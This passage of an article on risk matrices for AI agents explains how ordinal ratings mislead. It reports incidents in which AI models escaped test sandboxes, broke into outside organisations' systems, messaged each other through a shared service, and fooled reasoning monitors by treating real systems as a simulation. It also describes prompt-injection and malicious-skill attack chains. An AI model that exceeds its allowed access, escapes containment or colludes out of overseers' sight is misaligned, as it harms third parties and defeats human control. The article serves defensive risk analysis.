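| D | 15% | $600,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| E | 60% | $150,000 | Medium | $90,000 |

In all three cases, the chance (as a fraction) and the loss (in millions of dollars) add up to 0.75. Among risks with this property, every risk rated low is larger than every risk rated medium. Someone who used the matrix to choose between a low risk and a medium one would therefore be wrong every time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Eight to Late (2009) explains this part of Cox's argument and adopts the description "worse than useless".

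Real risks won't follow such a neat line, but an agent's more severe failures do tend to be rarer. Agents often make small mistakes in staging but rarely lose a production database.

Multiplying scores doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on the numbers chosen for each rating. Suppose a team scores low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, as Van hamme and colleagues do. A risk with medium likelihood and medium impact scores 2 × 2 = 4 and ranks above one with low likelihood and high impact, which scores 1 × 3 = 3. If the team scores "high" as 5 because its worst outcomes are much worse than its medium ones, the second risk scores 5 and moves ahead. The ranking changes even though the failures haven't, and the team may never have discussed the numbers behind it.

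The table should give the estimated chance and loss next to the words, as ranges if necessary. The average loss shouldn't decide everything, since a small company might survive a hundred losses of $4,500 but not one of $450,000. The worst outcomes therefore deserve a separate limit, such as the example company's rule about critical failures.

### When people read the same word differently

The examples so far assume that everyone would give a failure the same rating. Eight to Late cites research by Budescu and colleagues, which found that people can differ enormously in how they interpret verbal descriptions, even when given specific guidelines on what the words mean. If a reviewer writes "low" to mean 15% a year and the head of engineering reads it as 1%, the head of engineering accepts a risk 15 times as large as intended.

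People also avoid the ends of a scale. The same article reports an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. If people score likelihood and impact independently and both follow that pattern, about 56% of risks fall into four of the matrix's 25 cells, so the table gives little help in choosing what to fix first.

Raters agree more easily on the highest and lowest risks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that wrote its own analysis of OpenClaw, rates code injection through skills as critical, and OpenClaw rates credential theft by a skill similarly. This is some reason to trust the ratings at the top of the list, but it is little evidence for those in the middle, where most ratings fall.

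Two people can find where they disagree by rating each failure independently and recording both ratings before they discuss it. A wide gap often means that they imagined different events. For "the agent deletes staging", one may have pictured a database that can be restored within an hour, and the other the loss of a week's test results.

### The case for keeping the matrix

People still use risk matrices after decades of criticism, partly because the alternative is often no analysis at all. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* attributes their appeal in a field with few data to their simplicity and to traffic-light colours that seem to need no explanation. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends them as an effective way to present data and, with a good facilitator, to get timely results from a workshop. He accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing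 an agenda can produce misleading ratings with them.

In a reply to Cox's article, Talbot supports its conclusion, which he reads as a call for caution and for careful explanation of the judgements behind a matrix. He also objects that the article's only table of consequences is a poor example of how to define them. Better definitions help raters agree, but they wouldn't correct the order of failures A and B, which are already defined in dollars and percentages.

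Better design also helps, but people still make mistakes. The Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge drew a matrix whose cells grow as the risk increases, a shape the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. When the centre tested whether people could use the matrix to decide which of several risks to fix, participants answered only 11 of 18 questions correctly.

A risk matrix for an agent is therefore a reasonable way to start a meeting. It can show that an engineer and a finance director disagree about how bad a leak would be, and discussing the disagreement may reveal a missing control. The decision to accept a risk should use the estimates and reasons from that discussion, because the cell's colour doesn't record them.

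### Controls that nobody checked

People commonly use a matrix to rate a hazard again and demonstrate that a control is effective, as Pickering notes in *Risk matrices*. A lower rating should follow from evidence about the control, but in many tables the rating is the only evidence.

OpenClaw's table rates the effectiveness of each control in its skill marketplace. The VirusTotal malware scanner is rated "High when enabled" and a language model's review of new skills "Medium-High". Both depend on settings and keys that an operator has to supply, so the ratings apply only when someone has turned the controls on. The table gives no test results for either.

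Anthropic discovered in 2026 that a control it relied on was missing. Before releasing a model, the company tests how well the model can attack computer systems without the safeguards that block such behaviour in its products, so the tests are safe only if the environment is isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left an outside partner's test machines connected to the internet, and that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew that this was false.

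A risk table for those tests could have listed "attacks on outside systems" as protected, with "no internet access" as the control, and the entry would have looked right. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January 2026, so the entry would have been wrong for at least some tests months before anyone noticed in July.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It paused the tests and made several changes:

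- It now verifies that an environment has no unintended internet access before each evaluation begins.
- A classifier watches for attempts to leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- High-risk tests inside the company run with stronger isolation.
- Outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards have to commit to similar practices, including written limits on what a model may access.

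A column for the last check would have exposed this failure if it recorded an attempt to connect from inside the environment, rather than a partner's assurance or a line in a design document. The date of the check also matters, because a setting that was right in March can be wrong in April. If someone rebuilds the environment before each run, they have to repeat the check each time.

An entry such as "no incidents found" can also mislead. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a group of runs with internet access, which Anthropic later learned contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The second search is much stronger evidence that there were no further incidents than the first, so the evidence column should record what was searched.

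### Rows that fail together

Separate rows can make protections look independent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environments where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test environments had no general internet access and most agents were supposed to work alone. But all the agents could use one internal service that supplied software packages. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in that service and also used it to exchange messages.

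A table would normally list "agents can't reach the internet" and "agents can't communicate with each other" in separate rows. Here both restrictions depended on the same service, and both failed when it did.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour. They covered most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A company-wide table that listed monitoring as a control, but not the environments it covered, would have misled readers about these tests, where monitoring was needed most.

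OpenAI has since changed its environments so that one compromised workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It continuously tests these boundaries with simulated attacks. It also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tool-using training and evaluation runs of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It paused some training while it made these changes.

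Many of the example agent's rows also share components. Listing each component with the rows that depend on it makes this obvious.

| Component | Rows that depend on it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly database copy | Deletion of production with a stray password; deletion of production through the build server; deletion of staging | Both production failures rise from serious to critical, and a staging deletion becomes permanent |
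| Second reviewer | Back door in the main branch; hostile script on the build server | Whoever steers the agent can get code approved and then reach production |
| Hypervisor | All eight failures that the laptop setup protects against, wholly or in part | The agent may reach keys, files and internal machines |

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the hypervisor has a flaw the agent can exploit, and someone enters 2% in all eight rows that depend on it. If the eight failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 15%, the chance of two or more would be about 1%, and all eight protections would almost never fail in the same year. Because they share a cause, there is a 2% chance that all eight fail together, and otherwise none of them fails. Reading the rows as independent therefore overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates the chance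 of losing all eight.

A "depends on" column lets a team sort its table by component and find these groups. This works only if people enter the specific component that blocks the action. In OpenAI's case, entering "network isolation" would have hidden the dependence on the package service.

Controls can also depend on the model they are supposed to check. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the records of its incidents and found that they would have missed the most worrying one. The monitors read the model's reasoning and, as a result, treated the environment as a simulation in which nobody was being harmed. However, the monitor that Anthropic uses to block actions during a test reliably caught this behaviour. A team that lists a reasoning monitor and the model's own good judgement as two safeguards should therefore note that a failure of the model's judgement can also cause the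 monitor to fail.

### Chains that single rows hide

A failure that is harmless alone can be serious as a step towards another. OpenClaw deals with this better than most projects, because it lists three attack chains beneath its matrix. In the first, an attacker publishes a hostile skill, the skill gets past moderation, and it collects credentials. OpenClaw rates the first and last steps as critical, but it rates getting past moderation as medium, gives it the lowest priority in the matrix, and leaves it out of the summary of recommendations.

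That could be sensible, because blocking any one step breaks the chain, and OpenClaw recommends sandboxing skills immediately. But if the sandbox took a year to arrive, moderation would be the main thing stopping a hostile skill from reaching the user's credentials. The priority of one step depends on the state of the others, and the matrix doesn't show that dependence.

Chains can also make a table overstate the risk. In OpenClaw's third chain, an attacker plants text on a web page, and an agent that reads it sends data to the attacker. Each step has its own row, rated high. The data is stolen only if both steps succeed, so a manager who counts the rows as two separate high risks is counting the same theft twice.

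The example agent's route to production through the build server would also have been hard to spot in a table that lists each risk in its own row, because neither pushing a branch nor storing a deployment credential looks alarming on its own.

To show such combinations, a table needs a column for what each failure makes possible next. The team can then follow the entries to the worst outcome, rate the whole chain and assign it one owner. OpenClaw links failures into chains but doesn't rate the chains. An attack tree shows these chains more thoroughly, provided the team updates the table when the tree changes.

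### Ratings that go out of date

Most likelihood ratings for attacks depend on an assumption about the attacker's skill, and AI models are quickly making that assumption outdated.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but cautioned that its simulations were easier targets than real companies. AISI's later network, Zero Energy, took five months to build and had much stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

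AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The table uses figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
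| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An "unlikely" rating for this kind of attack in a risk table, based on tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, would have been reasonable at the time but badly wrong one model generation later. The people who built the network made the same mistake, even though they had far more information than an ordinary company.

The test conditions limit how much the result should change a residual-risk table. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, one Windows security feature was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK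 Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying they don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. A company with such a team has less reason to raise its residual-risk ratings than one whose defences run unattended at night.

Help Net Security reports that Haigh nevertheless advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expects openly available models to reach comparable skill during 2027, since they trail the leading ones by four to six months. This gives companies a rough deadline for reviewing any rating that depends on attackers being unable to use such a model without its safeguards.

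Residual-risk ratings are most likely to mislead when they treat the scarcity of expertise or the need for long preparation as protection. Nassi and colleagues relied on both when they gave lower ratings to attacks on protected Gemini assistants. Breaking into a network is a different task, but such ratings are harder to defend when a model can do specialist work in 15 hours.

The "protected" label on a risk can also become outdated. Replacing the example agent's model with a more capable one weakens the claim that the hypervisor has no flaw "the agent can exploit", even though the laptop hasn't changed.

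Each rating should record its date, the agent's model and the model a plausible attacker could use, so that readers can tell when it is out of date. It should also record the harness and safeguards, because the same model can behave very differently without them. In a test OpenAI built after its July incident, running the model with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A low rating measured in the product would not have predicted the model's behaviour in the company's own tests.

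Some ratings should fall over time, since newer models may make fewer mistakes and resist planted text better. A company that only raises its ratings will eventually spend money on the wrong risks.

### What no column can expose

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. A "last checked" column would have shown a recent date and a good result, because nobody knew about the flaws that the agents found. A table can record the assumption that no such flaws exist, but it can't show that the assumption is false. Protection against unknown flaws has to come from the design: a second barrier that doesn't depend on the same component, less for the agent to reach if it escapes, and a monitor that can stop it.

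A residual-risk table has no row for a failure that nobody has imagined. Anthropic had never tested what its models would do in a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Its pre-release checks therefore gave no warning of behaviour this severe. The company has added such tests, and says that other gaps probably remain.

After an incident, a team can update the correct row of the table but misidentify the cause. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. Later analysis changed its view. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 continued to take offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was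 unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, and says it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. A table updated in July would probably have led to better isolation but no change to the models' training.

A table also depends on people telling its owners what they have seen. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. An owner column would have listed someone to tell, but it couldn't have ensured that anyone told them. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders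 to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
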